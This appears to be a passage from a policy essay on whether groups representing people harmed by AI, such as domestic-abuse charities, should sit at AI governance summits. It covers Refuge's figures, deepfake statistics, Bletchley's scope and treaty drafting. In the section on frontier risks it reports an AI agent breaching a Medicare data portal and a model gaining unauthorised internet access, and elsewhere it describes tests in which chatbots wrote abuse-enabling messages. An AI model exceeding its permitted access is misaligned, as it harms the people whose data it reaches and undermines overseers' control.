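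### What Refuge's referral figures measure

Referrals to Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse rose by 62 per cent over the whole of 2025, from 512 to 829, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at 'alarming' rate, charity warns*. Refuge says the last three months were the busiest quarter on record but gives no figure for that quarter.

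The same percentage appears elsewhere with different comparisons. In a December newsletter, Refuge (2025) used it to compare the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. Brodie compared those nine months with the whole of 2024. Brodie's version would mean 829 referrals by the end of September and none in the record quarter that followed, so it is probably a mistake. Reports also differ on age. Refuge reported a 24 per cent increase in referrals of survivors under 30, while The Independent reported that 24 per cent of referrals came from people under 30.

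In the newest figures, from April 2025 to March 2026, Refuge counted 967 referrals, up 78 per cent from 542 the year before. Economic abuse, such as forcing a woman to take out car finance, featured in 414 of them, up from 198. Referrals with no reported economic abuse rose about 61 per cent, from 344 to 553.

These numbers measure demand for one British team. They don't measure how common technology-facilitated abuse is, because most victims never reach a specialist, or how fast it is growing, because more people now recognise it. Refuge's December newsletter attributes part of the rise to the team's growing reputation, and its January issue mentions increasing awareness (Refuge, 2026). The totals also don't separate cases that involve AI, so they aren't evidence of a surge in AI abuse.

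Individual cases may be more useful to a forum than the totals. If a caseworker meets five women whose partners tracked them through the same brand of smart ring, the manufacturer and the regulator would want to know that week, even though five cases are too few for a national estimate. Refuge's staff have reported abusers secretly recording women with smart glasses, and Brodie says that some abusers have practised abusive behaviour on AI companions before trying it on a partner. A national survey would take much longer to pick up either practice, and would do so only if someone had thought to ask about it.

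### The deepfake figures quoted at the UN

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes at the opening of the UN Dialogue in July 2026. According to the UN's *AI Governance*, she said that a reported 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 per cent target women and girls. Neither figure matches those in the two reports that most such statistics come from.

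The older report, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), came from Deeptrace, a deepfake detection company, and counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. The newer one, from the cybersecurity firm Security Hero, counted 95,820 in 2023. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking service in Northern Ireland, compared the two after politicians there quoted them.

| Source | Deepfake videos that are sexual | People shown in sexual deepfakes who are women |
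|---|---|---|
| Ajder and colleagues, 2019 | 96% | 100% |
| Security Hero, 2023 | 98% | 99% |
| Baerbock at the UN, 2026 | 99% | 96% |

Most likely, someone took the 96 per cent figure from the 2019 report and the 99 per cent figure from the 2023 report, then swapped them. Gerry Carroll, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, had used the same pair in the right order in January. His office told FactCheckNI that it had found such figures in a press release from the End Violence Against Women Coalition, a campaign group. Baerbock had quoted the 99 per cent figure correctly ten months earlier, in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

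The mistake hardly alters her point, since by any version of the figure nearly all known deepfake videos are sexual and nearly all the people in them are women. The counting method is a more serious limitation. Ajder and colleagues counted only videos, so their total leaves out most of what an undressing app produces. They searched pornographic deepfake sites thoroughly but looked on YouTube mainly at channels devoted to deepfakes, which probably raised the sexual share. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, for *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had searched little beyond English-language sites.

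The team identified the people in the videos by taking names from the titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers mostly well-known people. Ninety-nine per cent were entertainers. A teacher whose former husband made a video of her would probably not be in Wikidata, and he might have sent it only to her colleagues. The statistic that politicians use to draw attention to ordinary women is therefore based almost entirely on videos of celebrities. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a later study of a single site, also covered published videos. It counted 43,000 of them, showing 3,800 people, as of November 2023.

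Organisations that work with victims hear about cases like the teacher's, though their records can't show how common such cases are worldwide. They might also tell a forum to worry less about deepfakes. Brodie complains that discussions of image abuse jump straight to deepfakes, and that discussions of stalking focus on spyware when much of it happens through compromised email or iCloud accounts. Refuge, for example, might tell an official that a shared password is a more urgent problem than the newest AI danger.

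### Testing AI models on abuse

Researchers have begun to build knowledge of abuse into tests of AI models. Prakash and colleagues collected questions about technology and abuse from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora, and put 193 of them to four chatbots. These were two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for people experiencing abuse, Ruth and Aimee, which run on Claude and GPT. Two researchers checked 268 answers to genuine requests for help against guidance from organisations such as the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV). They rated 86 per cent as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

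Much of the mistaken advice was suited to a different kind of attacker. The chatbots recommended securing the home wi-fi when the abuser evidently lived there, and changing the passwords of accounts that the couple shared. They repeatedly failed to warn that changing settings could provoke him. Other advice was bad for different reasons, such as using a GPS jammer, which is illegal in the United States. Ruth and Aimee, which are marketed to survivors, did no better than the general models, and they also answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers. Marketing a chatbot to survivors therefore doesn't guarantee that it includes what their advocates know.

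The researchers asked survivors to judge only whether someone could act on the advice. In a survey of 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse, some called the answers overwhelmingly long, and others raised the cost of the suggested equipment or the danger of escalation. None of the researchers had experienced partner abuse, although two had trained as advocates and worked with survivors. The team tested models from 2024 and early 2025 but not the reasoning models of the time, so the error rates are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

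Newer models have different weaknesses. In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch sent six AI systems 1,600 prompts each, asking for messages that justified digital abuse, such as tracking a woman or sharing intimate images of her (*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, 2026). Four systems refused fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them, so the researchers tested both systems further, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the victim was the man's partner or someone he hardly knew. Calling her "my wife", or something similar, made the systems comply 4.4 times as often in one case and 10.8 times as often in the other.

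Those multiples overstate the overall danger, because the researchers deliberately drew many pairs from kinds of prompt that had already got through. Claude complied with only 3.4 per cent of the full set, or 0.7 per cent if replies with a warning don't count. The pattern is still striking, since police and courts long treated violence at home as a private matter. When the researchers told a system that its answer was harmful, it acknowledged this, but at least 96 per cent of the prompts that had worked did so again in a new conversation.

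The same three researchers reversed the situation in *Same violence, different answer* (2026). This time the user is a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises for refusing and says it is all her fault. The researchers put eight versions of the request to seven models in nine languages, and native speakers with experience of gender-based violence checked the scoring. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. In one English reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash told her that the boyfriend's argument was manipulation, then drafted a letter agreeing to turn on location sharing.

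Most safety tests focus on users who want to do harm. This woman is polite and sincere, and the harm comes from giving her what she asks for. An engineer might reasonably score the letter as a helpful answer, but an advocate would recognise the situation and talk it through with her before writing anything. Some people would object that an adult is entitled to write to her boyfriend without a chatbot's approval. The researchers' decision to count refusal as protection is debatable, but someone has to think of the test before people can debate how to score it.

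### Does the knowledge need a seat?

These examples support the first part of the knowledge argument well, at least for abuse, but they support the second part less well. Freed and colleagues published the abusive-partner threat model in a paper any engineer could read, and university researchers designed the tests of chatbots, which a safety institute could copy. Officials can also talk to the charities. Melanie Dawes, who runs the British communications regulator Ofcom, spoke at Refuge's summit on technology and abuse and urged companies to "think like perpetrators" when they design products.

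There may be too much written evidence for anyone to use properly. Egriselda López explained in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue's co-chairs had to compress all the written submissions and discussions into one summary. Written evidence also tends to arrive before there is a draft to comment on. Brodie might not think to mention headscarves in a general submission about AI, but she would probably notice if a draft defined intimate images too narrowly.

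A forum can get that kind of correction by emailing its drafts to charities and answering their comments. It might learn even more by hiring a caseworker for six months to work alongside the people who design its tests. The advantage of a permanent seat over both arrangements is that the organisers cannot stop asking when the answers become inconvenient. How much that matters depends on how far one trusts the organisers to keep asking by choice. Apple, for example, could have asked such groups before it launched the AirTag.

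A second objection is that caseworkers know nothing special about engineered viruses or AI systems that escape human control. This is correct, and Collins and Evans would agree. Security specialists have studied disloyal employees for decades, so they don't need a domestic-abuse charity to explain attackers who already have legitimate access, even if abuse does teach a general lesson about them. But the objection applies equally to other participants. Summit organisers may ask a virus specialist and the chief executive of an AI company to approve a declaration that covers coercive control, though neither has special knowledge of it.

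The most troubling objection is that testifying can hurt the person who does it. Prakash and colleagues used existing questions and single replies instead of observing survivors' real conversations with chatbots, partly because they feared retraumatising the survivors. But a 2015 meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues found that people who took part in trauma studies usually did not regret it, though those with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress were more likely to feel distress. Research interviews are normally confidential, however, while a speech at the UN stays online, where an abuser, an employer or the speaker's children can find it.

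Some survivors want to speak in public, and organisers who stop them in order to protect them are making one more decision on their behalf. Survivors who speak should know beforehand who will be present and what the forum will publish, and they should be able to withdraw. For many purposes, though, a forum doesn't need anyone's personal story. Caseworkers can describe patterns across many cases without identifying anybody. A forum can also pay survivors to read a draft at home, under another name, and mark what is wrong with it without disclosing what happened to them.

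## Who decides what "safety" means

A caseworker can correct a forum's paragraph on image abuse only if the forum has decided to write one. Someone often makes that choice before the invitations go out.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that choosing which issues are debated is itself a form of power. Robert Dahl and others had studied power by asking who got their way in disputed decisions. Bachrach and Baratz thought this overlooked people who could keep a question from coming up for decision, limiting public debate to matters "comparatively innocuous" to them. In one of their examples, a professor plans to raise a complaint at a meeting. The professor stays silent because few colleagues might support the complaint and the institution's structure would make it almost impossible to resolve, so the minutes would show no dispute.

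Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined "nondecision-making" as confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. They also warned that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will accept may seem to control Congress when he has really adapted to it. Similarly, if a summit host left legal liability off the agenda for fear that AI companies would stay away, the companies would have shaped the agenda without asking for anything.

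Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from the general bias of an institution, and that ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. The first objection matters for AI summits, because an agenda that omits sexual deepfakes would look the same whether a company lobbied against the subject, the host openly left it to another forum, or nobody at the planning meeting thought of it.

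### Bletchley's two risks

Bletchley is easier to judge than most summits because the host explained its choice. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI. These harms can be deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic, and can affect anyone from one person to the whole world. The definition therefore covers a fake nude sent to a woman's employer.

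The summit was to focus on two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to keep in line with their intentions. The government said that much more powerful models might arrive soon and that nobody could predict well what they would do. It called misinformation, discrimination and mass automation serious too, but said that national governments and other bodies, including the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the Council of Europe, were already working on them. It also wanted a small, focused discussion among about 100 people.

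The boundary depended on the type of model as well as the type of harm. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the summit, left out powerful systems that could do only a narrow range of tasks, such as the image generator DALL·E 3. Refuge's main concern about AI that week was image generators. The paper's introduction also didn't name image abuse among the wider risks it left to others, although it gave only examples of those risks.

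There is no sign that anyone kept the subject out on purpose. The new offence of sharing altered intimate images was six days old, so ministers could reasonably have thought they were dealing with the subject at home. In Debnam's terms, this looks more like general bias than covert control.

The government did consult people who were not on the guest list. The technology secretary held a roundtable with civil-society groups, and the public could put questions to officials on social media. The government also held four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, and promised that the results would feed into its planning. The first three partners are research bodies or learned societies and techUK represents technology companies, so none of the four was an organisation made up of people harmed by AI or a service for them.

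The discussion at Bletchley was also broader than the summit's official focus. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four topics, the last of which was the spread of AI through society and its effects on discrimination, jobs and public information. But most of the civil-society organisations that had come for the summit were not invited to it and met at the British Library instead.

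### The dispute over the narrow scope

The open letter that the TUC helped to organise complained that the summit dwelt on remote dangers. It also argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible, because a government that cannot get a company to remove a fake nude, or to explain why its software rejected a loan, has little practice at restraining the same industry when much more is at stake.

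Critics also linked the summit's agenda to its guest list. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, one of the letter's organisers, said that the government had excluded people who were experiencing harm and let businesses that profit from AI set the agenda. She added that British public bodies were already using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale. If so, the government had a reason to prefer a summit about private companies' future models to one about its own departments. That would fit the pattern Bachrach and Baratz described, though a motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

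The US government made part of the critics' case. On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She called for action on cyber-attacks and AI-made bioweapons, but said that some harms already happening "also feel existential" to many people. According to RNZ (2023), her examples included women whose abusive partners threaten them with explicit fake photographs. An elected politician raised domestic abuse without a charity beside her, which is evidence that governments can represent these women. But she did so in a speech at the embassy, where nobody was negotiating a text.

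Defenders of the narrow scope could reasonably answer the charge of neglect by saying that frontier risks were the neglected subject. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI shortly before the Paris summit, observes that many international forums discuss AI broadly but no other major one concentrated on the most advanced systems. By CSIS's count, Bletchley also brought in nine countries, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Campaigners against biased algorithms could try several other forums, but diplomats who wanted to discuss loss of control with Chinese officials had few.

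The size of the possible harm also matters. *Big bang, low bar* defends taking extreme risks seriously and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still want a few governments to spend two days on preventing it.

Some people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe so that they can write their own rules. *The AI Safety Summit was a success*, an opinion piece in UKTN, responds by asking readers to imagine that tobacco executives had been more open about the dangers of smoking. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss every warning from the industry, but it doesn't settle who should have seats in governance forums, because an executive can sincerely fear a product and still prefer regulations that suit the company.

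The British plan to leave other harms to other bodies partly worked. The Council of Europe, for example, later completed its convention. Sending a subject to another forum is a fair answer only if that forum takes it up, and a better one if the people affected have access to it.

### Are frontier risks still speculative?

In 2023 it was reasonable to call loss of control speculative. CSIS reports that the delegates at Bletchley themselves judged that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled" and posed no existential risk.

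The models of late 2026 are far more capable. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models broke into its toughest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

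AI systems have also begun to act outside their permissions. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for eleven days because one had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

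None of these events was a catastrophe, and people still dispute forecasts of human extinction. But neither of the two risks chosen at Bletchley is still speculative. Critics accused that summit of ignoring harms that were already happening, and a summit that dropped these two risks now to make room for image abuse would also be ignoring harms that have started to happen.

The same progress has weakened the old reason for leaving image abuse out. General-purpose systems now produce pictures, and Grok, the system in the 2026 scandal over sexual images, comes from a frontier developer, so an organiser could no longer exclude the subject on the grounds that image generators are narrow tools. The organiser could still argue that humiliating one woman is not a danger on the scale of a bioweapon, and victims' groups would have to answer that the harm is also large because so many women suffer it.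 The Medicare breach also suggests that loss of control can affect an identifiable community, in that case patients whose records a government holds. A patients' association would therefore have a reason to attend a session on loss of control, a subject that once seemed to concern only computer scientists.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Much of the dispute assumes that attention is zero-sum, so that concern about catastrophe leaves less for women targeted with deepfakes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction argument into steps and doubts each one. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and encourages companies to steer public debate towards the future, and that these effects draw effort away from present harms. According to the paper, hype may have other causes, for instance, and companies also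 talk about immediate harms because those harms damage their brands.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. In the third and largest experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant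 they would be.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, and people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

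This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, though the participants came from an online panel and five headlines are not the same as years of news coverage. Other research suggests the two causes could even help each other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Anyone who wants voters to care about frontier AI may therefore have a practical reason to discuss present harms first.

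But survey respondents can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about deepfakes, while ministers have limited time to divide between the two. A two-day summit also has a fixed number of sessions, and its declaration has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. To find out, a researcher would have to count the hours, staff and research money that governments gave to each subject before and after Bletchley.

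The time and staff available for AI safety can also grow. A host can add a day or a second set of sessions to a summit, and a government that becomes alarmed about AI may hire people to work on several dangers. The attention of heads of government and chief executives is harder to expand. Zero-sum reasoning is therefore fairly accurate for the leaders' session of a summit, but much less so for a safety institute with a growing budget. There, the question is what managers tell the new staff to study.

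### From "safety" to "security"

In 2023, ministers told the UK Parliament that the new AI Safety Institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

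Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology. He wrote that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months, and that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, most of whom were American, put bias, misinformation and job losses among the most pressing risks of AI. People might still expect a body with "security" in its name to concentrate on crime and weapons.

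Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told the press it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address these harms. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also quotes Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, who called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Kyle's letter is a partial answer to Birtwistle because it names where the work would go. But funding fairness projects is not the same as having a public body that tests the most capable models and can tell their makers what it found.

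After the renaming, the institute still worked on some present harms as well as future ones. It gained a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and one of the team's subjects was the use of AI to make sexual images of children, which was already happening. The announcement did not mention sexual images of adults, although sharing altered ones was also a crime. A charity like Refuge could have argued, within the government's own definition of security, that the team should study both. It would have found it harder to argue for studying police algorithms that underrate the danger a woman is in, because the fault there lies in a public service and no crime need have taken place.

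Apart from Kyle, the announcement quotes only the institute's chair and the chief executive of Anthropic, which had just signed a partnership with the government. It quotes nobody who works with victims of the crimes it lists. This does not show that Anthropic influenced the institute's scope, or that officials failed to consult victims' organisations. But a minister could change the scope of an important safety body by announcement, and those organisations had no forum in which they had a right to object.

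### Wider agendas

Meanwhile, the summits had moved in the other direction. Velasco lists five streams of work for Paris in 2025: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation, trust, and global governance. Safety was one part of the stream on trust. Supporters of the Bletchley approach disliked the result, as did some of its critics. ARTICLE 19, one of those critics, found little discussion of risks of any kind. The UK government refused to sign the closing statement, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about security.

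The AI Action Summit had a broad agenda, but its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Few people discussed this limit. A group representing civilians harmed by AI-guided weapons would have found that none of the summit texts covered its subject, whoever the host was.

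The New Delhi summit had seven themes, including skills, energy, science and access to computing power. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but that the conversation had moved on and the worst had not come true in the past two years. The summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section on secure and trusted AI that recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and the importance of security. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "rights" or "women". Amnesty International complains in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) that concerns about human rights in India itself were "papered over".

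The UN Dialogue in July 2026 had four themes, which the United Nations had published as proposals during its consultation: AI's opportunities and social implications, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. The UN's consultation page links each theme to clauses of the General Assembly's resolution. Together, the themes cover all seven subjects that governments had negotiated into the resolution and add no others. The many written submissions came later, so they could influence what people said under each theme more easily than the choice of themes.

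The arrangement also separated safety from rights. The safety theme was largely about making different countries' rules compatible, while accountability and human oversight came under human rights. An organisation of women targeted with deepfakes would naturally have gone to the human-rights discussion, where it might have found a sympathetic audience, but the people discussing how to make systems safe were in a different session. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists human rights and the protection of children among the final text's recurring themes, along with the need for more computing power and skills in developing countries.

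### Does breadth weaken a summit?

Velasco argues against broad summit agendas. Leaders already discuss AI at the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other meetings. They cannot attend them all, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive. Those who do come cannot engage deeply with five or seven subjects, and some subjects will get little attention. Each new host then finds it harder to build on the last summit, while promises on unrelated topics accumulate until nobody can keep track of them.

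Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before New Delhi, applied this reasoning and predicted that the summit would achieve little. It contrasted the summit with Bletchley and Seoul, where a relatively small group of countries had agreed on concrete steps. The prediction was mostly right, since the companies' two promises were the main specific results. But breadth may not be the only reason. The US administration had changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new government, which distrusts global oversight, would probably have resisted strong commitments even on a single topic.

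There is also a case for a broad summit agenda. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise or circumstances of the Global South. For a country with little computing power, access to the technology may be more urgent than the behaviour of a model in a Californian laboratory. A summit limited to the risks of frontier models would treat the priorities of the countries that build them as everyone's. One proposed compromise is two tracks, a small one on advanced AI and a wide one on public benefit, though campaigners would have to monitor whether chief executives attended both.

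The dilution argument is about how many subjects a summit covers, so it is not a good argument against giving affected groups seats. Velasco wants the series to involve civil society and suggests equal representation for each participant category on planning committees, with governments keeping the final decision. An affected-group organisation on the planning committee of a narrow summit would have more influence over the agenda than one with a booth at a broad summit. It might not get image abuse onto the programme, but it would be present when the other members decided what counted as misuse.

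### Who ran New Delhi's 793 events

A wider agenda may not give affected groups as much influence as the campaigners who ask for it often expect. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights organisation, analysed the 793 public events on the summit's programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent, and multinational companies and industry associations ran about another 35 per cent. If these two sets of events do not overlap, roughly 200 were left for universities, foundations, campaigners and everyone else.

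Two hundred events is still far more than Bletchley offered. Gupta's stronger evidence is that chief executives had a roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but labour leaders, human-rights defenders and marginalised communities had no meeting of similar standing. He also found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" filled the programme, while "human rights", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries.

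Gupta calls this a rough keyword analysis and gives no counts for individual words. Speakers can also discuss discrimination in a session with "growth" in its title, and he published his article the day before the summit opened, so he could not report what anyone said. He is also a critic of the Indian government. But the pattern is consistent with the published declaration and with the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions on the day the chief executives attended.

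A broad agenda gives affected groups more places to speak, but the host can still choose the session titles, the rooms and the final text. The right to propose an agenda item is useful at a narrow summit too, especially if the organisers have to reply in writing. Suppose Refuge had proposed image abuse for Bletchley. Ministers might have answered that the new criminal offence had dealt with it, and Refuge could have pointed out how rarely reports of intimate-image abuse led to a charge. Refuge might still have lost the argument, but the government would have had to decide and give a reason.

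## What inclusion and exclusion changed in AI and online-abuse rules

Written rules usually go through several drafts, so it is possible to check whether something a group asked for appears in a later draft. This is better evidence than claims about what the charity Refuge would have changed if it had been on the Bletchley summit's planning committee, which can only be guesses. Four recent processes allow this check: a treaty on AI, a code for the makers of advanced models, a British regulator's guidance on women's safety online, and the laws that followed a scandal over sexual images in January 2026.

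For each process, it helps to know what access the groups had, what they asked for, how the text changed, and who else wanted or opposed the same change. The last is the easiest to neglect. Ministers sometimes adopt a charity's proposal because they had already decided to make that change, and campaigners have an interest in claiming the credit. A match between a request and the final text is stronger evidence of a group's influence if the request was specific, came before the change and had no powerful government or company behind it.

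### The Council of Europe closes its drafting group

Each of the Council of Europe's 46 member states had a vote in the committee that negotiated its AI convention. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries took part without a vote. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a study of the talks that draws on interviews, reports that 68 people from civil society, universities and companies also took part without a vote.

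In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a drafting group open only to states, so that countries' positions would not become public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* repeats Euractiv's report that the committee never formally decided on the proposal, but the secretariat wrote it into the minutes as if it had. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the United States had pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty. The officials Hoxtell cites explained the closed group differently, saying they wanted to work quickly and thought delegates would speak more frankly if their positions stopped leaking.

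Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* names four of the excluded organisations: AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations. They protested that the decision broke the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation. None of the four is mainly an organisation of people harmed by AI, so the case is better evidence about civil society in general than about affected groups.

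The groups could still attend plenary meetings, speak at them and comment on drafts that the committee sent them. But the drafting group's documents were confidential, so the organisations could not consult their members about them, and they had little time to comment. Before the last meeting, in March 2024, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that followed the talks, complained in *The CoE Convention on AI* that civil society would have less than 24 hours with the revised text. Some organisations repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure that somebody had noticed them.

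### What the groups wanted and what they got

Throughout the negotiations, the groups wanted the convention to bind companies as fully as public authorities, and they opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) put both demands to governments six days before the last meeting began. The signatories included women's organisations such as the Women Lobby of Slovenia and Féministes contre le cyberharcèlement, a French group that opposes online harassment. Binding companies matters a great deal to women targeted with sexual deepfakes, because private companies make most of the tools used to make them.

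The groups lost on both points. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature that September. Article 3 requires states to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", but it may choose to do so either by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures". A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the convention altogether. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiation documents and concluded that the drafters had lowered the level of protection.

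Hoxtell credits civil society with some smaller successes. One is the requirement in Article 16 to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under that article, states must also consider "where appropriate" the views of people whose rights are at stake. Another is a phrase in the security exemption saying that exempt activities are understood to still comply with international human-rights law. The groups also got some language on environmental impact into the treaty's explanatory report.

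Hoxtell cites the same interviewee for all three successes, although a second interview supports the general claim that the groups' arguments affected the wording. In the first, the groups may have defended an existing plan rather than added a new one, because a draft method for assessing risks was already circulating with the first version of the treaty in 2022. On security, they had a strong ally in the United States, which could have won the softer phrase without them.

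### Would an open drafting group have changed the treaty?

Shutting the groups out of the drafting probably doesn't explain the treaty's gap on private companies. Statewatch points out that the first draft, which the committee wrote before it excluded them, already applied only to the public sector. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for government uses of AI, since Congress had not agreed on how to regulate companies. Britain, Canada and Japan supported them. The European Commission, one of the two most powerful participants in the talks, wanted a treaty that covered companies by default and let states opt out. That was much closer to what the campaigners wanted, but the Commission lost. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly lost too, and CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports its regret.

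On national security, the United States and the EU reversed positions. The United States wanted security included, partly so that governments with poor human-rights records could not sign without accepting limits in that area. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to negotiate on the subject, and the exemption stayed. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) criticises the exclusion of defence but notes that the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its competence, a limit that a charity in the drafting group could hardly have changed.

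The committee also kept companies out of the drafting group. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others took part in the plenaries, but Hoxtell found that they said little because they could see early on that the treaty would not cause them problems. Their attendance fell considerably after a full draft came out in July 2023. They still got most of what they wanted, because governments wanted it too.

An open drafting group might have helped the groups with details. They had the most success with the wording of particular clauses, where seeing a draft early is most useful. Seats could also have exposed who was weakening the text, which the United States appears to have wanted to prevent. It is doubtful that publicity would have changed the US position, given the limits on what its negotiators could promise.

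The convention is still not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through its own AI Act. Norway made a similar promise about companies when it signed, while Ukraine chose other measures. Campaigners have much of what they wanted on companies in the EU, but mainly because of the AI Act, which other people negotiated in Brussels.

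### A thousand participants in the EU code of practice

The European Commission admitted far more people when it organised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2024, nearly 1,000 participants joined four working groups chaired by the experts who wrote the text. Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend large online meetings, but only a few could speak at each.

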